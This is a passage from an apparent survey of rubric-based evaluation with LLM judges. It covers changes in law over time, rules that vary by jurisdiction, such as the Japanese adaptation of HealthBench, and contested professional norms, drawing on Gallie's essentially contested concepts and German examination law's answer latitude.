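TALD-Bench tests models as answerers, so it provides only indirect evidence about LLM judges. A judge has to choose between versions of the law if the criterion is "cites the applicable provision", but not if the rubric author has already specified the version, as in "cites Article 52 of the old Contract Law". The models in the study usually got this choice wrong. If the judge and the answerer both tend to apply new law, the judge will mark the answerer's mistake as correct. A rubric written by a language model, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, could contain the same error unless the reference answer prevents it.

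There is little evidence on how automated judges handle new legal material. *LP-Eval* (Xu, Lindholm and colleagues, 2026), a small study, had models read paragraphs from decisions of the EU's Court of Justice and state the legal rule in each. Five of the ten decisions were well established and much cited, and five were recent. Two people with legal training, a final-year student and a researcher with a doctorate, graded 100 of these statements from 1 to 3. Their grades averaged 2.66 for statements from established cases and 2.35 for those from recent ones, a statistically significant difference. The open model GPT-OSS graded the same statements, and its grades did not differ significantly between the two groups.

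The judge's overall agreement with the experts was high, at 0.91 and 0.93 on a statistic related to kappa and suited to lopsided ratings. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.94. But most ratings were high, so a judge could agree with the experts on nearly everything and still miss the statements they marked down. Anyone testing a judge for use on changing law should therefore compare its marks with the experts' separately for new and old material.

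Xu and colleagues' result doesn't show that the judge accepted wrong law. The experts found statements from recent cases wordier and more tied to their source, but about equally faithful to the decision (2.94 against 2.97). The team's legal experts suggest that the recent decisions may simply be structured differently. With only ten decisions, one or two awkward ones could account for much of the gap. GPT-OSS also wrote half of the statements it graded.

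### Devices that absorb change

Authors can write the date into the task. If a task says that a company acquired a machine on 3 March 2025 and placed it in service in June, and rules out an election for the lower rate, the answer stays the same unless Congress changes the law retroactively. If the question is about advice, the task should also give the date of the advice, so that a later change in the law doesn't make a good answer look careless. A date alone isn't enough. The case facts in TALD-Bench came from real judgments, and the models still chose the wrong law, so the author also has to state in the criterion what follows from the date.

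If one rubric must grade cases with different dates, each criterion can have a validity period. For the machine, two criteria are worth 8 points each. One requires an answer of $40,000 and applies to acquisitions up to 19 January 2025, and the other requires $100,000 and applies to later ones. A third criterion, worth 4 points, always applies and requires the answer to cite section 168(k) of the tax code. The validity period must refer to the acquisition date, because a period based on the grading date would give the wrong result for every older purchase. If a rule changes in only some jurisdictions, the criterion must also specify where it applies.

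The scoring formula then needs a small correction. A perfect answer about the March purchase earns 8 + 4 = 12 points. PRBench's formula gives it 12/20, or 0.60, because the sum of positive weights includes a criterion that no correct answer could meet. The program should first discard criteria whose period doesn't cover the case, then divide by 12.

Authors can also link each criterion to a particular version of its source. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, did this for Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese medical benchmark with 6,411 criteria. Each criterion that makes a medical claim has an evidence record with the issuing organisation, the document's year and version, the supporting passage, and details such as the patient group and any threshold. Before the team accepted a criterion, a language model compared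 it with about 40,000 documents and flagged missing evidence or a mismatch with the case. Physicians reviewed each flag.

When a professional body revises a guideline, the team can search the records for every criterion that depends on the old version and send those back for review, instead of rechecking the whole benchmark. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested this process on successive versions of a guideline, so nobody knows how many affected criteria it would miss. The process also takes continuing work. Even with weekly searches and a standing panel of experts, NICE took an average of 29 days to publish an update to a COVID-19 recommendation after deciding it was needed, and a training run could use thousands of outdated rewards in that time.

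*SoK* proposes giving the rubric a version number and using the same version of the judge throughout, so that every answer is held to the same standard. If an author corrects a criterion halfway through, the program has to regrade the earlier answers. Keeping the same judge is harder when a company supplies the model over the internet. Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 under the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", and DeepSeek assigned both names to a different model in April 2026. A developer who kept using those names would have switched judges without changing any code.

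### What remains for people

Transitional cases are the easiest of the remaining problems to handle, because an authority has often set rules for them. China's Supreme People's Court did so for the Civil Code. If the parties made a contract before 2021 but had to keep performing it afterwards, the Code governs disputes about the later performance. The older law generally governs disputes about earlier events. Exceptions allow the Code to apply where it better protects people's lawful rights or where the older law had no provision on the point.

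A rubric can include these rules, but someone must still decide which event the dispute is about and whether the Code protects the parties better. Huang and colleagues point out that searching for the law in force on a given day doesn't settle this, because the right day must be known first. A lawyer can make that decision once when writing a task about a known case. If the rubric must cover new cases as they come in, a lawyer may have to review each one that spans the change in law.

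New rules that nobody has interpreted are harder to grade, because careful rubric drafting cannot supply the missing authority. The bonus depreciation law passed in July 2025, but the IRS did not publish its guidance until January 2026. That guidance is interim, and according to Parker Tax Pro Library, taxpayers may rely on it until proposed regulations appear. An adviser in autumn 2025 had the new statute and the regulations written for the old one, and could only argue about how well they fit together. The delayed standards for high-risk AI systems leave a similar gap, because they are meant to provide technical solutions for complying with the law. In these cases a rubric can give credit for saying that the question is open and for taking a defensible position, but a human evaluator has to judge whether the position is defensible.

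Someone also has to notice that a change affects a criterion. The EU amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" and replaced a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI with a duty to support such learning. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, lists two new bans that apply from 2 December 2026, one on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A lawyer who searched her rubrics only for the old deadline would miss all of these other changes.

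Versioned links would flag a criterion that cites an amended article, but they would miss one affected by a court ruling unless the author had also linked it to the relevant case law. They also can't be used to find criteria that haven't been written yet. A 2024 rubric on a record label's taxes would have no item on bonus depreciation for sound recordings, because the law didn't allow it then. To add one, a tax specialist has to read the new law and recognise that it gives the label a new deduction.

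## Rules that differ from place to place

An up-to-date rubric can still produce the wrong verdict, because the correct answer may also depend on where the user is. To call an ambulance for severe chest pain, someone in Japan should dial 119, while someone in Brazil should dial 192. This is jurisdictional variation, in which a question has different settled answers in different places.

In a professional dispute, by contrast, practitioners disagree even about the same case in the same place. Rules that vary by jurisdiction pass the second of the three tests, since each place has settled its own rule, but they fail the first whenever the grader doesn't know which place's rule applies.

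Court rulings can make a rule vary by place or leave it disputed. Suppose the appeals court for the north of a state holds that an email counts as written notice to a landlord, and the appeals court for the south holds that it doesn't, which lawyers call a split. Tenants in the north and south each have a settled answer, so a grader can assess advice to either using a rubric that names the court. In the west, where no ruling binds the local court, the norm is disputed, and naming the court doesn't help the grader.

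### Adapting a medical rubric for Japan

*JHealthBench-L* provides the most detailed evidence on how place affects a rubric. It made two Japanese versions of 79 HealthBench conversations in which patients and other lay users ask for health advice. For the first, GPT-5.5 only translated the conversations and their 1,030 criteria. For the second, physicians adapted both to Japanese practice, which left 1,022 criteria. For example, they replaced American blood-pressure categories with those of the Japanese guideline, and an insurer's list of approved providers with the screening that Japanese municipalities and employers offer.

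Eighteen models answered each conversation three times, and an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, graded the answers. On the adapted rubrics, Qwen's marks agreed with the physicians' final marks at a kappa of 0.70, while individual physicians agreed with each other at 0.51. The physicians marked no answers under the translated rubrics, so Qwen's accuracy on criteria found only in those rubrics is assumed.

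The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree by comparing every pair of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ (all pairs)

The tau across the 18 models was 0.817, which means that 139 of the 153 pairs of models kept their order and 14 swapped. The average score rose only from 0.424 to 0.451. A developer who saw just these figures could reasonably conclude that translation was good enough.

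Verdicts on single criteria changed much more. In 44 cases the conversation was identical in both versions, so the researchers could grade the same answers under both rubrics. The judge reversed 17.7% of its verdicts on criteria with modified wording, and 25.5% where the adaptation had rebuilt a criterion's content for Japan. Some of these reversals are noise, since an LLM judge doesn't always give the same mark twice, and it also reversed 7.3% of its verdicts on unchanged criteria.

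Place doesn't explain every reversal, because the physicians also repaired defects in the original rubrics and polished the wording. Two language models sorted the changes by reason. They agreed that 335 criteria were adaptations to Japan, 58 were general improvements and 231 differed only in wording, and they gave mixed labels to another 148. The adaptations were concentrated in certain types of criteria:

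| Type of criterion | Criteria | Adapted to Japan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 442 | 173 | 39% |
| Accuracy | 301 | 109 | 36% |
| Context awareness | 162 | 42 | 26% |
| Communication quality | 75 | 8 | 11% |
| Following instructions | 41 | 3 | 7% |

Criteria about medical content often don't work in every country, while those about clear writing mostly do, so an author with limited time should check the medical criteria first.

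One of the 44 cases concerns acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's emergency number, not to drive, and to consult #7119, a Japanese advice line. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the adapted one. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, and its rubric gave 9 points for naming a Brazilian emergency number. None of the 54 answers from the 18 models earned those points. When the criterion used the Japanese number instead, 48 did, and the other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number. The translated rubric also penalised answers that didn't suggest taking aspirin.

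### Why a stable ranking can hide wrong verdicts

All 18 models lost the same 9 points for the emergency number, so that error did not affect their ranking. Other changes partly cancelled out in the average. On the 44 cases with identical conversations, the average score rose by 0.018, too little to distinguish from no change.

A ranking also doesn't show how far apart two models are. Under the translated rubrics, Qwen3-8B scored 0.338 and a version further trained on Japanese text scored 0.386, a gain of 0.048. Under the adapted rubrics, they scored 0.317 and 0.425, a gain of 0.108. A developer deciding whether the Japanese training was worth its cost would have seen less than half of that gain with the translated rubrics alone. The larger 32B versions of the two models differed little from each other under either set of rubrics.

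Wrong verdicts do more damage in training than on a leaderboard, because small differences between answers to the same prompt steer the model. Suppose 15 of 16 answers tell the Japanese user to call 119 and one says 192. Under the Brazilian criterion, that one answer earns 9 points more than it should, and if the answers are otherwise equal, the algorithm makes the model more likely to give it in future. If all 16 give the correct number, the model gets no reward for it. On a leaderboard, the same criterion would only make every score too low.

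The JHealthBench-L team didn't train any models on the two sets of rubrics, so nobody has measured how large this effect would be. It would depend on how often a model produces the foreign answer, because an answer that never appears among the 16 can't earn a reward.

### Why changing the names is not enough

Adapting a rubric for use elsewhere can require changing its criteria as well as replacing foreign names with local ones. The team showed its physicians why, using a pilot case about a cough syrup that is not part of the final dataset. The original rubric, for a conversation in Italian, penalises a statement about the syrup's ingredients. The corresponding Japanese product has a different formulation, so the statement can be accurate there. If an editor changed only the product's name, the rubric would deduct points for a correct answer. The adapted criterion therefore also changes what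 triggers the penalty, so that it still serves its original purpose.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to spot. When two more physicians reviewed each adapted rubric, they found five criteria that still contained foreign assumptions, although all five looked Japanese at first glance. One type of error was a Japanese name for a service that doesn't exist in Japan. A search for foreign words would miss it.

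### When nobody states the place

People often ask about rules without saying where they live. To see how models answer such questions, Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination, and removed every clue to a country. They gave the prompts to seven American and Chinese models, in English and Mandarin Chinese, with three sets of instructions. An annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded which country's rules each one assumed.

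Without added instructions, the American models assumed US law in 29% of their answers to English prompts and Chinese law in 43% of their answers to Chinese prompts. Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When told to give a single answer, the seven models together assumed US law for 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese law for 53.3% of the Chinese ones, and every model showed the same tendency. Someone in Canada who asks in Mandarin about unemployment insurance could therefore get a fluent explanation of the Chinese system.

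The prompts were bare noun phrases, whereas real users usually give more context. The study also can't show that language alone causes the pattern, because the translated wording and the companies' hidden instructions may contribute. But the problem does occur in practice. Wang and Suresh cite a report of Canadian accountants who had to correct AI-generated tax guidance based on US rules.

A rubric can make this guessing worse, much as the demand for one answer did when it raised the share of the American models' answers that relied on a single country's rules from 37% to 76%. If a criterion gives points for stating the tenant's notice period and none for asking where she lives, an answer that guesses correctly scores higher than one that asks, and training on that rubric would encourage guessing.

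An LLM judge may also have default assumptions about which institutions apply, which is partly why Wang and Suresh chose a human annotator. A judge that shares the answerer's default would miss the error, as can happen when the law changes. The study tested only answers, so it doesn't show how often judges miss such errors.

### Unequal knowledge of different places

Even when a prompt states the place, models are more accurate about the law of some places than others. For *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 legal problems from Reddit posts to remove signs of location, then asked three models to solve each one for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had to cite a law and summarise it, and two lawyers compared the summaries with the actual texts. Because the problems were the same for each city, the researchers could compare error rates directly.

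| City | Responses with any error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Minor errors include citing a neighbouring subsection. Major ones include summaries that have nothing to do with the cited law.

Curran and colleagues suggest that models may have seen more text about the laws of larger jurisdictions. Some of the Sydney results fit this explanation. Errors appeared in 39% of responses citing the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, and in all 32 responses citing the tenancy statute of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney. Another possible explanation is that California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, which may be easier to learn. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London. The study can't separate these explanations, and its models date from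 late 2024, so current error rates may be quite different.

Automated judges recall the rules of some places less accurately than those of others, which gives rubric authors another reason to write the rule itself into the criterion. For example, a judge that relies on memory for a tenancy provision is more likely to be wrong about Sydney than about Los Angeles.

In another study, an LLM judge appears to have failed on the law of a less documented country. Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context*, collected questions from a Facebook group where Bangladeshis ask lawyers for help. On 50 of these questions, Bangladeshi lawyers rated GPT-4.1 Mini's answers 4.25 out of 5 on average and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 3.96, a statistically significant difference when the two models' scores were paired by question (p = 0.001).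 The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the two models in the opposite order (3.61 and 3.77), and the same test found no significant difference (p = 0.355).

The evidence that the judge lacked knowledge of Bangladeshi law is weak. The lawyers' preference was by far the strongest on clarity and only small on factual accuracy. A second test, which compared all four models in the study, found no significant difference between these two models for either the lawyers or the judge. The judge also came from the same company as one of the two and may have been biased towards it.

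The main problem is that the study covered only Bangladesh, which every prompt named. The lawyers and the judge might have disagreed just as much over questions from London. To isolate an effect of place, researchers could give the *Place Matters* problems to one judge and have local lawyers in each city mark the same answers.

### Naming the place and adapting the rubric

The simplest solution is to state the place in the task, as PRBench's wiretapping task does with New Hampshire. The place must be specific enough for the question. Curran and colleagues named cities because local ordinances govern some everyday problems. Naming the country may be enough for a question about employment in Sydney, since the main employment statute is federal, but a question about renting there must name the state because state law governs tenancies.

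When a question leaves out the user's location, a rubric can reward the answer for asking. Wang and Suresh recommend either asking or stating at the start which jurisdiction the answer assumes. In JHealthBench-L, models scored lowest on context awareness, which includes gathering missing information, with an average of 0.379. Once the user says where she lives, the program can select the criteria that apply there, just as it selects criteria by date.

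Adapting a whole rubric to another country takes more work, but a language model can draft most of it. For JHealthBench-L, GPT-5.5 searched the web for sources such as Japanese government agencies, medical societies and drug package inserts. It then proposed a Japanese version of every criterion, with citations. A specialist physician compared each proposal with the plain translation. The specialists adopted the proposal for 80.7% of the criteria, kept the translation for 14.5%, rewrote 4.4% themselves and deleted the rest.

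Specialists adopted the model's draft 89.5% of the time even where it had changed a criterion's substance, so easy items don't account for the high adoption rate. They may still have accepted some wording because it was already in front of them. The physicians who reviewed the results didn't know whether a criterion came from the translation, the draft or a colleague, and both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria. Reviewers asked for changes more often when specialists had left a criterion as a plain translation (14.1%) than when specialists had adopted the draft (5.0%).

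The researchers also observe that the model tended to add detail, while physicians adjusted weights, split criteria and removed redundant ones. They take this as a reason to keep specialists involved. But they had instructed the model not to change weights or add, delete, merge or split criteria, so the study can't show how well it would have made such changes.

The team budgeted an hour of physician time for each conversation, including the two reviews, and paid about 860,000 yen in total. At an hour each, adapting all 5,000 HealthBench conversations to one country would take 5,000 hours, though many might need little change. Some of that work would have to be redone when guidelines changed.

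Local experts can also write the rubrics from scratch. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria, that 141 physicians built this way. This approach avoids inheriting foreign assumptions and lets local physicians decide what deserves a criterion. But it requires far more expert labour, and the result is no easier to use elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues warn that anyone using the benchmark in another health system would have to validate it again.

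### Cases that belong to more than one place

Naming a place may not determine which law applies when a case has links to several. Suppose a woman retires to France, dies there, and leaves a house in England. French courts generally apply the law of her last habitual residence to the whole estate, including the house, while English courts apply English law to land in England. Lawyers call this a choice-of-law question, and here the answer depends on which court hears the case. A rubric can account for that difference by naming the court.

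The facts may still be unclear. If the woman split each year evenly between the two countries, someone has to decide where she habitually lived before applying any of these rules. A lawyer may have to read the facts of each new case, as with disputes that span a change in the law.

Other cases fall under two sets of rules at once. American doctors commonly prescribe amphetamines for attention deficit disorder, but Japan bans travellers from bringing them in, even with a prescription. An American patient planning a trip to Tokyo needs advice that works in both countries. A rubric adapted to either country alone might have no criterion about carrying the drug across the border. A rubric writer who foresees the trip can add one, but every pair of countries has its own conflicts, and few practitioners know both sets of rules well.

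Some places also have too few people to write and check rubrics. Aftahee and colleagues report that Bangladesh has about 40,000 registered lawyers for more than 165 million people. The country applies Islamic law to personal status matters and customary law to indigenous communities, so a task that names only the country may not identify the right rule. A drafting model that searches published sources would find little on unwritten custom. Specialists there would probably have to write much more themselves than the 4.4% that Japanese physicians wrote.

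Repeated sampling could help direct scarce experts to the questions that most need them. Curran and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and evaluated its most frequent response. The more often a model repeated that response word for word, the less likely it was to contain an error (a rank correlation of −0.89 between repetition and error rate). A lawyer could therefore start with the questions on which the model keeps changing its answer. She would still need to check some of the consistent answers, because a model that always assumes US law could repeat the same wrong answer when another country's law applies.

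## Norms on which qualified practitioners disagree

A norm is contested when competent practitioners disagree about what is right even though the task specifies the date, the place and all the relevant facts. For example, two experienced lawyers can read the same statute and disagree about whether a tenant's email counts as written notice if courts elsewhere have split and no ruling binds the local court.

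Adding facts to the task won't help a rubric author here. What does help depends on what the practitioners disagree about.

### Evidence, values and interpretation

Practitioners may disagree about what the evidence shows. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite research in which pathologists' diagnoses of breast biopsies reached only 75.3% concordance, and 48% for atypia, a borderline category in which cells look abnormal but are not clearly cancerous. Later tests or the course of the disease may show which reading was better, but not in time for a grader who needs a verdict today.

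Other disputes concern values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers that language models gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same calibrated eight-factor rubric. Researchers usually want an intraclass correlation of at least 0.40 for such ratings, but the correlations in this study ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Agreement was lowest on answers about suicide and self-harm, where a mistake matters most, and highest on answers about ADHD.

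Some raters were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement well. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach, which put safety first, prioritized keeping the person engaged, or stressed cultural background. If someone hints at suicide, a psychiatrist who puts safety first may want the model to direct the person to a crisis line at once, while one who values engagement may worry that the referral will make the person stop talking. The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, so it shows that such disagreement occurs but not how common it is.

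Practitioners can also disagree about what a text requires. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three examiners graded the same 15 Thai bar exam answers under the official grading regulation, which ranks answers by whether the result is correct and how good the reasoning is. In three answers to a company-law question, the candidate reached the right result but cited only the general section, leaving out the good-faith exception that decided the case. The regulation has no rule for this omission. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

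The examiners agreed well on the other two questions. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for several graders, was 0.75 on the ten answers to those questions. On the five answers to the company-law question it was −0.34, which is worse than chance.

These disputes can be resolved in different ways, and some may never be resolved. Better evidence could settle a disagreement about a biopsy, and the Thai Bar Council could close the gap in its regulation with one sentence. A professional body could tell psychiatrists how to respond to suicidal messages, but a psychiatrist who followed the rule might still think it wrong. Many disputes involve both evidence and values. Doctors who disagree about when to start screening for a cancer may differ both on what the trials show and on how many false alarms are acceptable.

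### Disagreement that better information would remove

Experts can also disagree because the task left something out. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of disagreement in 60,896 yes-or-no marks that 186 physicians gave for HealthBench. Physicians judging the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

For 8,526 cases, other physicians had separately recorded what kind of uncertainty the conversation involved. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a split by 2.55, compared with conversations that had no uncertainty. If physicians split on 15% of the clear conversations, for example, they would split on about 31% of the unclear ones. Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (an odds ratio of 1.01).

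When experts split, a rubric author should therefore give them the missing facts and ask again before concluding that the norm is contested. This won't remove most disagreement, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation. Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians wouldn't do much either, because consistent differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks.

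HealthBench's consensus criteria mostly concern conduct, so the result for medical ambiguity doesn't show that doctors agree on open medical questions. Two doctors can agree that an answer expresses suitable uncertainty while preferring different treatments. Criteria about hedging had the lowest rate of splits of any group, at 19.2%. This suggests that a rubric can sometimes grade how an answer handles an open question even when it can't grade the conclusion.

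### Essentially contested concepts

Some disputes may have no end even in principle. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Gallie's examples included art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life. He considered these disputes genuine because respectable arguments and evidence support the rival positions, even though no argument can resolve them.

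Gallie illustrated the idea with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. There are no official judges or points, and the title belongs to whichever team plays best. Every bowler needs some speed, direction, height, swerve and spin, but each team weights these differently. Supporters of the fast team and supporters of the accurate team each sincerely call their own team the true champions.

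Gallie set seven conditions for calling a concept essentially contested. The concept must express a valued achievement, and that achievement must be complex, have parts that people can rank differently, and be open to unpredictable changes. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept and have some appreciation of their criteria. All sides must accept the authority of a common exemplar, such as an admired early team, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves what they all value. These last two conditions separate an essentially contested concept from a merely confused one.

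The quality of a reply to a suicidal person fits Gallie's conditions about value, complexity and ranking well. Suppose two psychiatrists agree that reply A deserves 9 out of 10 for safety and 4 for engagement, while reply B deserves 5 and 9. If safety counts for 70% of the total, A wins by 7.5 to 6.2. If it counts for 30%, B wins by 7.8 to 5.5. The order changes when safety's share falls below about 56%, and the ratings don't determine what that share should be. This is why Gallie thought a points system for his championship would be difficult, if not impossible, to run. A client can sometimes settle such a conflict by stating a preference, but psychiatrists who weight safety differently disagree about what good care is.

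The label "essentially contested" does not fit every professional disagreement. The pathologists' dispute fails the first condition because atypia is a finding about tissue, not an achievement. The Thai dispute depends on a gap that the Bar Council could fill at any time. A rubric author who calls such cases essentially contested may stop looking for a ruling that would resolve them. Even for the psychiatrists, low agreement can't show that they share an exemplar or that competition between their approaches improves care.

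Gallie also took seriously the objection that people may be using one word for two things. If one psychiatrist calls a reply good because it reduces tonight's risk and another calls it good because the person will return tomorrow, scoring the two criteria separately might remove the dispute. Jafari and colleagues' rubric already had separate factors, and agreement was still poor. But they found that the psychiatrists tended to rely on an overall sense of risk instead of distinguishing the factors, so in practice they may have applied the factors mostly as one.

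### The case against grading contested questions with a rubric

The argument that a rubric can't grade contested questions runs as follows:

1. A criterion names one position as correct.
2. On a contested norm, more than one position is defensible.
3. A judge marks each answer against the criterion as written.
4. So some defensible answers will be marked wrong.

The third premise describes a judge working as intended. The second needs checking in each case, since experts who disagree don't always regard each other's positions as tenable. The strict Thai examiner may think the other two are mistaken. But both lawyers might well concede that a court could rule either way on the tenant's email.

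The first premise is the weak one, because an atomic criterion checks only one thing, but that thing need not be the conclusion. The criterion "The response says that the email was valid notice" requires a particular conclusion. A grader can answer yes or no just as clearly to "The response takes a position on whether the email was valid notice and supports it from the statute's wording, its purpose or case law", and both lawyers' answers can meet that criterion.

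If a rubric gives 10 points for the conclusion "valid" and 5 for the reasoning, a perfectly argued answer for "not valid" scores 5/15, or 0.33. The same answer can score 1 if all 15 points go to the reasoning. Gallie's account supports grading the reasoning alone. He argued that people can recognise the logical force of an argument that doesn't convert them, and a grader must do this to give credit for reasoning towards a conclusion she rejects.

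However, the reply works only for disputes about conclusions. All three disputed Thai answers reached the correct result, and the examiners disagreed about whether the reasoning was good enough. A criterion that rewards good reasoning whatever the conclusion would not resolve that dispute. Whoever writes the criterion would have to specify which omissions matter, and so would have to take a side.

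### The answer latitude in German examination law

German examination law provides a model for crediting more than one position. An examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. According to *SoK*, exams that control entry to a profession affect the constitutional freedom of occupation, and the main authority for this answer latitude (*Antwortspielraum*) is a pair of 1991 decisions by the Federal Constitutional Court.

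The latitude means an examiner may not mark a defensible solution wrong, but may give it fewer points than a stronger one if it is weakly argued. Courts check in full whether an examiner marked a defensible answer wrong, but they give examiners more freedom in judging how persuasive or well structured it was.

A rubric that allows for this disagreement must do more than accept two conclusions, because a candidate's early decision can determine which questions come later. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for deciding whether the email was valid notice and 6 for working out when the tenancy ended as a result. A candidate who defensibly decides that it wasn't valid has no end date to work out. If the program still divides by 10, her best possible score is 0.40. If it drops the inapplicable criterion, as it can with criteria for another date, she can score 1 on the 4-point criterion alone.

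*SoK* recommends writing a separate path for each defensible decision and weighting its steps so that equal performance earns equal credit. The path for "not valid" might give 6 points for explaining what the tenant owes while the tenancy continues and how she can still end it. The rubric must also distinguish a defensible "not valid" from a mistaken one. After a mistaken decision, the judge should assess later steps against what the candidate decided, because German law forbids counting the same error twice. A new error in a later step still counts. If an answer contradicts itself, the judge must not choose a path just because it earns the most points.

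Nobody knows yet whether LLM judges can grade defensible alternative solutions fairly. *SoK*, published in October 2026, found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on such solutions or on errors that follow from an earlier decision. It rates the existing evidence as pointing against fair treatment of alternatives by judges with a single reference answer, and the question as untested for rubric judges and pairwise comparison. These ratings are one author's reading of the literature. The Thai results don't answer the question, because those examiners disagreed about how to grade the same answer, not about an alternative solution.

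The missing test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could take a real answer, have a lawyer rewrite it to reach the other defensible conclusion with equally good arguments, and give both versions to the automated grader. The rewrite should receive as much credit as the original. Researchers could also remove a decisive reason from the rewrite and check that its score falls. This would catch a grader that accepts any confident conclusion.

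### Why agreement between judges doesn't settle a norm

Agreement among several LLM judges, even when each grades independently, does not by itself show that the profession has settled the question, because LLM judges often agree for other reasons, such as a shared rubric.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) used three commercial models (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) as judges to score the work of 32 language models on 100 writing tasks. The judges repeated the scoring at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations. They ranked the 32 models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their scores for individual pieces of writing correlated at only 0.72.

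A smaller experiment used the work of just two of those models. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the judges' scores correlated at an average of 0.239. Song and colleagues then gave all three the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still let each judge write its own scoring criteria under them. The correlation rose to 0.622. They conclude that shared structure accounts for about 62% of the agreement:

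(0.622 − 0.239) ÷ 0.622 ≈ 0.62

Sharing a complete rubric instead of only the headings made little further difference to agreement, which rose slightly for one model's work and fell slightly for the other's.

The 62% figure is rough, because correlations can't be divided exactly into shares. It also comes from writing tasks and broad headings, so it may not apply to the detailed criteria that lawyers and doctors write. No human graded the work. When judges with separate rubrics disagreed, some may have been wrong, or each may have measured a different, legitimate quality.

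Judges can still agree on a mistake. In one example from Song and colleagues, model judges scored a pitch for a private school-tutoring business in China above 9 out of 10, although a 2021 policy had banned such businesses. When prompted to recall relevant knowledge before grading, GPT gave the pitch 3.7 and Claude 6.5, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. The ban was not in dispute, but a developer who saw only the judges' initial agreement would have had no reason to check it.

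LLM judges may also converge on the majority view on contested questions. Three examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the Thai answers. On the three disputed answers, 22 of the judges scored in or near the majority's range, three fell between the two sides, and one, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the strict, dissenting examiner without matching her consistently. Three answers are a small sample, and the result doesn't prove that the minority reading is right. But a developer who saw only the judges' marks would not learn that a qualified examiner disagreed.

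The usual way of choosing a judge makes this more likely. A developer compares several judges with a human panel and keeps the one that agrees with it most. If two of three panellists share a view, a judge that agrees with the third will score badly and the developer will discard it. The judge the developer keeps agrees with the majority partly because it was chosen for doing so.

### Majority votes, preserved disagreement and panels

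Suppose ten lawyers consider two equally well-argued answers to the tenant's question. Six choose "valid" and four choose "not valid". When asked which answers are tenable, nine accept "valid" and eight accept "not valid". The credit each answer gets depends on how the developer turns these opinions into a score.

| Rule | "Valid" | "Not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of first choices | 1 | 0 |
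| Share of first choices | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Full credit if at least half find it tenable | 1 | 1 |
| A panel rules that the email was valid | 1 | 0 |

A majority vote corrects random errors, but when lawyers prefer one side of a contested norm by six to four, it counts the four as wrong. The result also depends heavily on whom the developer recruits. If 60% of a profession holds one view and 40% the other, a random panel of three will have a majority for the less common view about 35% of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6).

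Averaging scores can produce a verdict that no expert holds. Marks of 1, 7 and 8 for a disputed Thai answer would average 5.3, which the regulation classes as "acceptable" reasoning, although one examiner would have judged the reasoning unusable and the other two good. Jafari and colleagues warn that training on such compromises between psychiatrists could make a model's behaviour unpredictable or therapeutically incoherent.

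An average can nevertheless look very reliable. *SoK* cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, but that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. A standard formula gives the same result:

reliability of an average = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of graders and r is the reliability of one. With k = 17 and r = 0.58, the formula gives 0.96, so another 17 similar professors would produce nearly the same averages, though individual professors would still disagree as much as before.

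Keeping the spread of opinions preserves more information, but a developer has to ask for those opinions in the right way. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of asking. In a forced choice, a rater must pick one verdict. With a response set, she marks every verdict she considers reasonable. Ten lawyers who all consider both answers reasonable might still split six to four in a forced choice, and so might ten who are certain that the other side is wrong. Only response sets would distinguish the two groups, because each lawyer in the first group would mark both answers and each lawyer in the second would mark one.

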